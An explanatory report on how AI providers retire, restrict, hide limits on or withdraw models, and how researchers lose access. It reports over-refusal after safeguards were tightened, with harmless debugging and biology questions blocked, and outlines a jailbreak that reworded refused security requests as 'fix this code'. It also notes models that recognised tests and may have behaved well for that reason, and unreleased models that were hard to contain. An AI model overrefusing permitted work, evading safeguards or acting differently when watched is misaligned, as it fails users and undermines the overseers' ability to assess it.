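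Anthropic has made more promises than OpenAI about what happens to a model after retirement. It acknowledges that retirement takes models away from some users who value them and from researchers who need them for comparisons, and that it creates risks for safety and for the models' welfare. It has committed to preserving the weights of publicly released models in the long term, and hopes to eventually make past models publicly available again. These commitments may matter a great deal to future historians and researchers, but they do little for developers, who cannot send requests to stored weights. OpenAI may sell dedicated computing capacity to customers who want to keep using a model after its shutdown, which is likely to suit large companies best.

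### How much behaviour changes

Behaviour drift is a change in how a model responds while its name stays the same. The best-known measurement dates from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same tasks, including 50 simple coding problems. The March version's answers ran without edits 52 percent of the time, and the June version's only 10 percent. Much of the drop came from extra formatting marks around the June version's code, which stopped it from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, the June version did better than the March one. Software that ran the model's code directly would have broken after the update, even though the code itself had improved.

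Evidence about newer models comes mostly from developers' complaints. In *Please don't discontinue Gemini 2.5 Flash*, Nick_D (2026) wrote that Gemini 3 Flash did worse on their company's internal tests, even after the team rewrote its prompts to follow Google's new guidelines. Another developer in the discussion tried Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the closest match in speed and quality, and found it far behind. On 1 December Google began rerouting requests for 2.5 Flash to a later Flash-Lite model.

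A developer who commented on *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* had relied on a preview of 2.5 Flash-Lite for one simple task. The developer said that Gemini 3 Flash made up answers 90 percent of the time on the same task, citing thousands of logs, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro would have cost too much.

These accounts show that the successor can be worse for a particular job even when the provider describes it as more capable. They don't show how often this happens, because developers whose migration went smoothly have little reason to post about it. Some of the drop in performance may come from prompts that still suit the old model better.

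A small builder may struggle to measure drift in its own product. Suppose the lease app's developer runs 200 test leases through both models. The old model gets 190 right (95 percent) and the replacement gets 184 right (92 percent). If the two models tend to make mistakes on different leases, chance alone could easily produce that gap. To have a good chance of detecting a true fall of three points, the developer would need about 1,000 test leases and the right answer for each one. With 60 days' notice, many builders will have to decide on weaker evidence.

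### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

A provider can also deliberately reduce a model's quality for some requests only. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would give weakened help with frontier AI development, such as building infrastructure for training large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

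Fable's limits on cybersecurity and biology sent affected requests to a less powerful model and displayed a notice. But its limits on AI development were "not visible to the user", who would receive an answer without learning that anything had been withheld.

Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as cover for monopoly.

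Anthropic argued that the limits avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's separate reason for hiding them. People can reword a request until it gets past a safeguard they can see, so a visible safeguard has to be robust and takes time to build. A hidden one can target a narrower set of requests and affect fewer innocent users, which let Anthropic release Fable sooner.

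The reasoning about probing is sound, and it applies to fraud detection too, but it mainly explains why hiding the limits was quicker. Anthropic could have delayed the release or started with a visible limit that was too broad. The company also had a commercial interest in slowing rival developers, which made outsiders less willing to accept a safeguard they could not inspect.

An innocent user caught by a hidden limit has no reason to appeal or try another model, because a weakened answer looks like an ordinary mistake. A developer may spend days looking for a fault in their own prompts, or conclude that the task is beyond current models. When a provider refuses openly, the developer can send the request to a second provider, count the refusals and decide whether the model is still worth its price.

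Testing would usually miss such a limit. If 0.03 percent of a builder's requests triggered it, a random sample of 1,000 answers would have a 74 percent chance of containing none. That rate is an average. The lease app would probably never trigger the limit, while a team writing software to train models might do so many times a day. Once that team knew about the hidden limits, it would have to doubt even the good answers, because it could not tell which requests the system had classified as frontier development.

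On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It promised to send flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8, an older model, and to give API users a reason for each refusal. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new system. The restriction on frontier development remained, although Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it. Builders had hardly any time to try the visible version before Fable 5 was suspended on 12 June.

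The reversal came quickly because Anthropic had disclosed the limits in the system card. Earlier in 2026, developers had complained that quiet changes to Claude Code made it perform worse, but they had no such document to cite. A provider that weakened answers without disclosing it could probably keep doing so for much longer.

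## When access is closed for safety or by government order

Anthropic gave safety reasons for hiding some of Fable 5's limits, but critics suspected commercial ones. Developers had a similar quarrel with Facebook in 2018, after an undisputed privacy failure.

### Facebook and Instagram after Cambridge Analytica

On 17 March 2018, newspapers revealed how Cambridge Analytica had obtained its data. Eleven days later, customers of a marketing software company began complaining that its tool no longer showed their Instagram audiences. The company's founder, quoted anonymously in Digiday's *'A power play'*, said there had been "zero communication" from Facebook, which owned Instagram.

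Instagram had announced in January that it would replace its API, starting at the end of July. Several marketers expected influencers to have to open business accounts and little else to change. Instead, Instagram cut the hourly limit on an app's requests from 5,000 per user to 200, and on 4 April Facebook brought the old API's shutdown forward. Apps could no longer look up the profile of any Instagram account. Facebook also restricted which apps could see a user's birthday or current job on its main network.

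Facebook said it made these changes to keep user data safe and prevent another Cambridge Analytica. The founder, who was by then trying to sell or redirect the company, called the Instagram closure a power play. Cambridge Analytica's data had come through the old version of Facebook's API, which Facebook had closed to most apps in 2015, and Instagram was not involved. The 2018 closures therefore came too late to stop that leak, although they made other leaks less likely. They also shut out companies that sold analysis of Instagram's audiences, while Instagram went on collecting the same data for itself. The speed of the closure is weak evidence of motive, because a company would move fast whether it was fixing a leak or exploiting a scandal.

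Facebook gave up very little. Several marketers saw no pause in advertising on the network over the next three months. Some developers were also little affected, including the analytics company Crimson Hexagon, which drew on several data sources, and the influencer agency indaHash, which had never relied on live requests to Instagram's API.

### How providers restrict a model they consider dangerous

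Providers of gated models can restrict access more finely than Facebook did, by giving vetted users capabilities that they withhold from the public. This is called trusted access. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and link them into working attacks. Its programme, Project Glasswing, let chosen organisations repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 American technology and financial companies and soon added about 40 more. Anthropic later got the US government's approval for a list of 111 others, many of them abroad, and then added about 50 on its own.

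The head start helps only the organisations Anthropic selects. A software company outside the programme has to defend itself with a weaker model than its larger competitors use.

For everyone else, the provider can send risky requests to a weaker model. In Fable 5, small automated systems called classifiers check each request and response for signs of hacking. When a classifier flags something, Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to flag many requests that are probably harmless so that it is harder to slip a dangerous one through.

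When attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can block more innocent requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 percent of those while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It will block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 innocent ones. The lease app would seldom be affected, but a company whose product looks for security flaws would often have legitimate requests blocked.

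Identity checks let a provider decide access user by user. Since April 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before they can use some of its models. Forrester's *Total Recall* expects providers to go further and collect the citizenship of their customers' employees, much as banks collect information under know-your-customer rules. Checking users this way is hard because a model may be several layers down in software that another company sells. A client alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that a sales tool or an automated agent can pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model without that person logging in to it.

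Providers also exclude whole countries. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China and other unsupported countries in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to companies more than half owned by firms from such countries, wherever those companies operate. It argued that Chinese law could force them to share data with the state, and that they could use Claude's output to train rival models. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent would have to be sold to regain access, regardless of its conduct. The ban also protects Anthropic from competitors, so it again serves both safety and commercial interests.

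Governments can influence these lists too. In spring 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos because it suspected the company had ties to China, and Anthropic quickly did so. Press reports identified the company as SK Telecom of South Korea, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

### Withdrawal as a safeguard

Many people who worry about dangerous models prefer gated ones partly because the provider can cut users off. If a developer publishes weights and then discovers that the model helps people build weapons, it cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can train away its refusals. A provider that keeps the weights can watch for misuse, close an attacker's account, fix a safeguard for every user at once or withdraw the model.

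The power to withdraw a model can also widen access. Farrell and Weiser showed that a company has more reason to open its platform if it is free to close it later. Similarly, a developer that could never withdraw a model would need to be much surer of its safety before release, and might not release it at all.

How much protection a withdrawal gives depends on what attackers would use instead. Let H be the harm that people would do with the model, r the share of that harm they could do anyway with other models, and C the loss to legitimate users. Withdrawal is worthwhile when

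H × (1 − r) > C.

For example, continued access to a model might cause 100 units of harm, while withdrawing it would cause 30. If 20% of the harm from access would happen anyway through other models, withdrawal prevents 80 units and is worthwhile. If 90% would happen anyway, it prevents only 10 and is not. Open-weight models raise this share as they catch up, so withdrawal works as a safeguard for a limited time after each release.

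A provider can use its control over access against a rival, as Anthropic did when it cut Windsurf's access to its models over a reported takeover. A government can use that control too by giving orders to a single company, whereas no government could have removed an open-weight model from the world's computers in an evening.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strict safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that asked developers to voluntarily show the government powerful models up to 30 days before release.

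Within days, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, or way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic showed their paper to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who describes the method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked it to review the code for security problems. When Fable refused, they asked it to "fix this code", then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

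Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. According to Herrera and Nolan, the administration set a 90-minute deadline and had given no earlier sign that it saw Fable as a threat.

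The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Simon Willison had written a script that sent Fable the word "hi" about once a minute. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) records that the model answered normally at 9:57 pm. At 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, the script received a 404 ("not found") error with advice to use Opus 4.8.

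Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but talks ended on Tuesday without a deal. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day.

#### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic then refused to fix or withdraw the model, which he saw as putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, not "based on a phone call." No other department had reviewed it, and Kessler said none had to.

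The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes a better argument than Sacks did. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get past the safeguards, the public had access to something Anthropic had said it should not have. On this reasoning, the scripts Amazon produced matter less than what they revealed about the safeguards on much stronger abilities.

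Officials were uneasy even before Fable appeared. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the growth of the Glasswing list had damaged trust, and that the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls. This makes it less likely that a single phone call caused the order, and suggests that the jailbreak was partly an occasion for some officials to do what they already wanted.

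#### The objections

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, Anthropic complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It believed that no developer could make a model fully jailbreak-proof, so applying this standard to everyone would stop all new releases. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

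Those results put r in the formula above close to 1 for the technique in Amazon's report. They don't show how many other bypasses existed or what those would have unlocked. Anthropic responded that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a method that broadly unlocked its hacking abilities. Three days of public use added little evidence either way.

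Moussouris agreed with Anthropic that the behaviour was ordinary defensive work. Anthropic chose Moussouris to read the paper, which is some reason to discount that judgment, but Moussouris also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and many others in the field reached a similar view without seeing the paper. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order.

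Some critics suspected that the order reflected hostility to Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner raised this possibility in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, which also notes that the order did not cover Daybreak, an OpenAI product with similar abilities. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. But the government soon asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first, DW reported. The government still treated the companies differently, sending OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic an order after its launch.

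Lawyers doubted that the government had the power to do this. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal basis at least plausible and thinks the rules fit best where someone receives the weights. But a customer who sends a prompt never does. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a user can copy a model's abilities by distillation. The essay argues that the rules do not treat handing over a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct much of that code.

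Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it ignored the letter, and it obeyed within hours. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. Developers could expect little from the courts in that time.

#### The conditions for return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It promised the government early access to its strongest models, computing power for testing, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion.

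Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the closing letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The letter also gives Anthropic's customers no direct protection. Developers will probably not regard the voluntary process as optional, because Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they skip it.

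#### What defenders and businesses lost

Anthropic had picked Glasswing's members because their systems most needed repair. They lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and foreign members waited longer to get it back. Meanwhile, attackers could keep using GPT-5.5 and the Chinese models.

The model that defenders got back was also more cautious, and Anthropic acknowledged that its new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine debugging is most of what defenders do, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes user reports that Fable also declined basic biology questions after its return. Nobody has published a count of these refusals, so it is hard to say how much work they disrupt.

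Most businesses lost little. Forrester attributes this to timing, as does Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, since few companies can build a product on a model in three days. Opus 4.8 also stayed available throughout, which helped anyone whose product could run on it. In the worked example where switching costs an integrated builder 50, the builder would also have lost its sales while it rewrote the product if the provider had shut down overnight.

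### The Pentagon as a dependent customer

Four months earlier the US government had complained about its own dependence on Anthropic. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits in the military's version and could not see how the military used it.

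That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, which bars a company from defence work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the 27th Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon formally designated it a supply-chain risk within days.

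A private builder that dislikes its provider's terms can only leave, but the state could threaten to force the provider to serve it. Leaving was still slow for the Pentagon, which gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic told the courts that the department was demanding six more months of supply from a company it had called a danger, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

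The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during an operation. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in one operation abroad, and officials took this as a warning. But the government eventually conceded in court that Anthropic could not access a copy of Claude once the military had installed it. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

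In September a second court, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one under a different and broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's response to the point about remote access, that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The Pentagon will need new versions, and Anthropic trains each one. The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference under this law.

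That reasoning applies to any customer with its own installed copy of a model. The copy protects the customer from a sudden cut-off, but the customer still depends on the developer for the next version. That dependence does not show that refusing a contract term is sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive acts, not a supplier openly enforcing its own terms, and warned that the next supplier would face the same threat. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October.

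### Models that stay inside the lab

Anthropic and OpenAI may soon decide not to sell their strongest models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, because the models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. The sources were anonymous, but neither company denied the debates in its reply. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so harmed the company.

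An Anthropic spokesperson also said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Unreleased models have already caused serious incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Refusing to sell a model keeps it from criminals but doesn't stop it from escaping its developer's control.

A builder that never had access to a model loses no investment and has no claim to notice, but it can still lose its market. One idea under discussion is that AI companies would keep a model to themselves and sell products that use it, in fields such as business software, science and mathematics. The companies would then decide which products use the model, and a builder in one of those fields would have to compete with them without access to it.

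The commercial incentives are mixed. Staff told Mills they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and release the models anyway, since token sales pay for much of the companies' computing. A company that gave up those sales would show that it took the danger seriously, but outsiders would have much less reason to believe this if the company replaced the lost income with income from its own products.

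## What lost access does to safety research and public oversight

A provider loses revenue when it cuts off a paying developer. Researchers seldom pay much, so cutting them off loses it little and may spare it some embarrassing findings. In 2023 and 2024, Twitter, Reddit and Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) all closed or restricted tools that researchers relied on. The effects on those researchers' studies give some idea of what people who test AI models could lose.

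### Three closures

Twitter had been the easiest large network to study. From 2021, its Academic API let approved researchers search the full archive of public tweets and collect up to 10 million a month for free. Twitter's APIs also let researchers check one another's work, as Bastos (2025) describes in *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs*. Researchers could not share full sets of tweets, but they could publish the tweets' ID numbers. Another team could send these to the API and get the same tweets back, apart from any that users had deleted.

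Twitter told academics in February 2023 that it would end free access. Anyone who wanted to keep reading 10 million tweets a month would have needed an enterprise package. Researchers had previously been able to get the Decahose, a live sample of a tenth of all tweets, cheaply. According to a letter published by Nieman Lab, Twitter's most expensive new package offered a fifth as many tweets at about 400 times the price.

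In September 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for access to data, surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at Reuters' request. Dang (2023) reported the results in *Elon Musk's X restructuring curtails disinformation research, spurs legal fears*. Of 151 projects, 30 had been cancelled, 47 had stalled and 27 had moved to other platforms, together 69 percent of the total. The other 47 were continuing. One of the stalled projects was about child safety on X. Most respondents blamed the API changes for cancelling or pausing their work.

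The Coalition recruited through its own members and academic mailing lists, and people who had lost a project had more reason to reply, so 69 percent is probably too high for the whole field. But the survey found more than 100 affected studies, and it could not count studies that researchers never proposed because they knew they couldn't afford the data.

One of the interrupted studies, *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023), examined whether Twitter enforced its own rules for advertisers. It identified ads using a data field that recorded which program had posted each tweet. During the study, the researchers lost both free access and that field. Twitter may not have wanted to stop the audit, since a former employee told Dang that the company ended free access because it urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs.

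X, formerly Twitter, also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in July 2023 after the group published critical reports about the site. In the Coalition's survey, 62 percent of respondents said they worried about legal action over their data or findings. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, but some researchers had already chosen other subjects by then.

Reddit's restrictions affected researchers mainly by cutting off Pushshift, an outside archive of the site's posts, in spring 2023. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research said that thousands of academics were using Pushshift at the time. In a letter to Reddit, Lofgren (2024), a Democratic member of the US House science committee, acknowledged that the company had been targeting large AI companies but complained that it had also harmed research tools and archives.

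Reddit reasonably objected that Pushshift kept posts users had since deleted, but researchers who study moderation need to see the posts that moderators removed. Baker and Kadiyala (2026), in *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit*, explain that only moderators can now use Pushshift, each for their own community, so other researchers can no longer use it to reproduce past studies. Their software records posts as they appear and then checks what happens to them, while staying within Reddit's limit of 144,000 requests a day. Researchers can use it to repeat an old study's method on new posts, but not to check the old study's data.

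Reddit also invited researchers to apply for more access. Sarah Gilbert and Brandi Geurkink reported in Fast Company Middle East's *Why Reddit's decision to cut off researchers is bad for its business* that many applicants had heard nothing after six months. Gilbert's laboratory at Cornell got an answer only through a personal contact at the company. Other researchers downloaded unofficial copies of the old archive, with no assurance that they were complete or legal. Reddit has since begun working with OpenMined, a privacy organisation, on secure systems in which researchers can analyse its data, according to OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access*.

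Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Journalists and researchers had used it to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Tens of thousands of people had access to CrowdTangle, but Meta had reportedly admitted only several hundred researchers to its replacement, the Meta Content Library, according to Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool*. Journalists at commercial news organisations could not apply for access.

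The Coalition surveyed CrowdTangle's users three months before the closure and received 36 responses. *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports that 32 respondents expected the closure to hinder their work. Eleven had applied for access to the replacement, Meta's Content Library, and four had received it. The sample was small, and respondents were predicting the effect on their work. A joint investigation described in CJR's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* compared the two tools on eleven points and found that the Content Library had fewer features, although Meta called it a better research tool.

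### Europe's legal right to data

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to data that a platform cannot withdraw at will. The right covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of its population. Under Article 40(12), these companies must let qualifying researchers collect public data from their sites. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and study risks to the EU, but they can live anywhere.

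Article 40(4) covers non-public data. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, vets the researcher and sends the company the request. This route opened in October 2025, after the European Commission wrote the detailed rules. For public data, companies still handle the applications themselves.

For *Post-Post-API Age*, Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected 180 survey responses from researchers and interviewed 19 people about how the public-data route worked. The table shows the status of applications on four platforms at the time of the survey.

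| Platform | Applied | Accepted | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 31 | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| TikTok | 21 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta Content Library | 19 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| YouTube | 11 | 5 | 0 | 6 |

Across the four, 20 of 82 applications had succeeded, and more than half had received no answer. The survey relied on volunteers. Some applicants gained access later, so the final success rate was probably higher.

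The interviews suggest why so few people gained access. A doctoral student who had studied climate debates on Twitter for years applied to X to examine how politicians discuss climate change. X replied that the application was incomplete or lacked the detail to meet the Act's conditions. Another researcher, who wanted to study hate speech, disagreed with X's reason for rejecting the project but found no way to appeal. TikTok rejected researchers outside universities, although the Act also covers other non-profit bodies.

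People who got access often found the data poor. One researcher asked TikTok's API for a politician's videos from a single month. The API returned ten, then nine on a second try, although the politician's profile showed twelve. Meta's library gave researchers only Facebook pages with at least 15,000 followers, which excluded many politically important pages in small countries. A platform can therefore formally comply with access requirements while giving researchers data they can't use.

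#### Scoring the platforms

In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tried to measure compliance across the 19 services they counted as subject to the Act's rules for very large services in 2024. They read the companies' developer terms and transparency reports, along with published accounts of researchers' experiences. Two people rated each service against eight provisions of Article 40, from 100 for full compliance down to −25 for a policy that contradicts a provision. Social media services averaged 32 percent, search engines 45 and app stores 12. Averaging the detailed ratings for four companies gives Meta and Reddit 59 percent each, X 16 and TikTok 13.

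These percentages are less exact than they look. Some of the audit's labels do not match the Act. For example, the audit marks all four companies down for breaking Article 40(6), which it treats as a duty to supply historical data. That paragraph only sets out what a platform must propose when it asks to change a data request. The companies' documents also date from before the regulators' route opened. Article 40 did not yet apply to Reddit, which still scored as well as Meta.

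The "paradox" in the title is that platforms restrict outside access as they rely more on AI. Burnat and Davidson match eight AI launches with eight restrictions, each pair less than six months apart. Large platforms release AI features so often that almost any restriction would fall close to one, so the pairs are weak evidence of cause. Their comparison of researchers with commercial customers is more convincing. All four companies gave business partners extensive data while citing privacy to limit academics' access, even though universities also sign data agreements and undergo security checks. This suggests that revenue mattered more than privacy, though it doesn't rule out a privacy motive.

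#### Enforcement against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million. One of its three findings was that X had stopped researchers from collecting public data independently and had put obstacles in its own application process, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X had 90 working days to respond to this finding. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan and gave it six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

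X therefore has until about mid-January 2027, almost four years after Twitter announced the end of free access. X has asked a court to overturn the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join its challenge. The law can restore access, but too slowly to help a study of a current election or a doctoral student with three years of funding.

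In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit and ChatGPT to the services covered by the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act, Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*. Those rules begin to apply four months after a company is notified of its designation. The Commission listed ChatGPT as a search engine because the Act has no category for very large AI services, according to Bruns's (2026) conference report, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Researchers will probably gain little from the Act's right to public data, since ChatGPT's conversations are mostly private. Access through regulators could matter more. But the designation covers the chatbot, so it is unclear whether it helps researchers test the same model through OpenAI's API.

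### Why testing a model takes more than an API key

Developers can switch to a better model when theirs is retired, but researchers cannot use a replacement to check a published result, because testing a different model is a different experiment.

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI told users that it would shut down Codex, a model that wrote computer code, on the 23rd, and recommended its newer chat models instead. It had offered Codex for free during a long trial. (OpenAI later reused the name for its coding agent.) Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. After complaints, OpenAI agreed to keep it available to researchers who applied for access. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that OpenAI had not explained who would qualify and that the arrangement was temporary.

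Providers now usually give more than three days' notice for established models, but they still retire many models before researchers have finished with them. Claude Opus 4.1 was available for 365 days. If a team began its experiments three months after the release and published nine months later, nobody could repeat the work on the same model once the paper appeared. Anthropic has promised to preserve retired models' weights, so it might be possible to repeat such studies later.

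Safety researchers also need permission to break a provider's ordinary rules. To learn whether a model will help with a crime, a tester has to ask it for that help, and the provider's automated systems may not be able to distinguish the tester from a criminal. Companies can also use their rules against people who report unwelcome findings. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen, who had shown that its model could reproduce frames from well-known films. When a model has hidden restrictions, like those Anthropic briefly put in Fable 5, a tester may record a deliberately weakened answer as the best the model can do.

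Even a tester with permission may not learn enough from a model's answers alone. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguished black-box access, which means only sending a model requests and seeing its answers, from access to its weights and internal calculations. A tester with the weights can search systematically for inputs that cause bad behaviour, or train the model further to see whether a hidden ability emerges. Casper and colleagues also argued that auditors need documents about how the company trained and tested the model. Ordinary API customers do not get these documents, the weights or the internal calculations.

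These deeper forms of access have become more important as models have learned to recognise tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, got early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, less than two weeks before release. Apollo saw no serious misbehaviour in its first tests, but the model often remarked that it was being tested and might have behaved well for that reason. Apollo therefore concluded that it could learn little without much more work, and did not give a formal assessment. More time and better tools for examining the model's internal workings would have been more useful to Apollo than more requests.

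### Research programmes and safe harbours

Some providers give researchers free credits to use their models. OpenAI has offered up to $1,000 through its Researcher Access Program, and Anthropic gives credits to people working on AI safety. These grants pay for many short questions but far fewer agent tasks. At the prices in the earlier example, where the input for a hundred-step task cost $30.30, $1,000 covers the input for only 33 attempts. The provider also still controls the model's version, safeguards and retirement date.

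A few specialist organisations get more access. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training, which helped METR judge whether GPT-5 might be hiding some of its ability. In exchange, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR disclosed this condition and said it had not applied to its other published reports. Such a review can legitimately protect trade secrets, but readers cannot see whether it removed anything else.

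Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models in mid-2025, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. This shows that a provider can allow deep testing by outsiders, even a direct competitor, when it wants to. But each company could offer access to its own models in return, which a university laboratory usually can't do.

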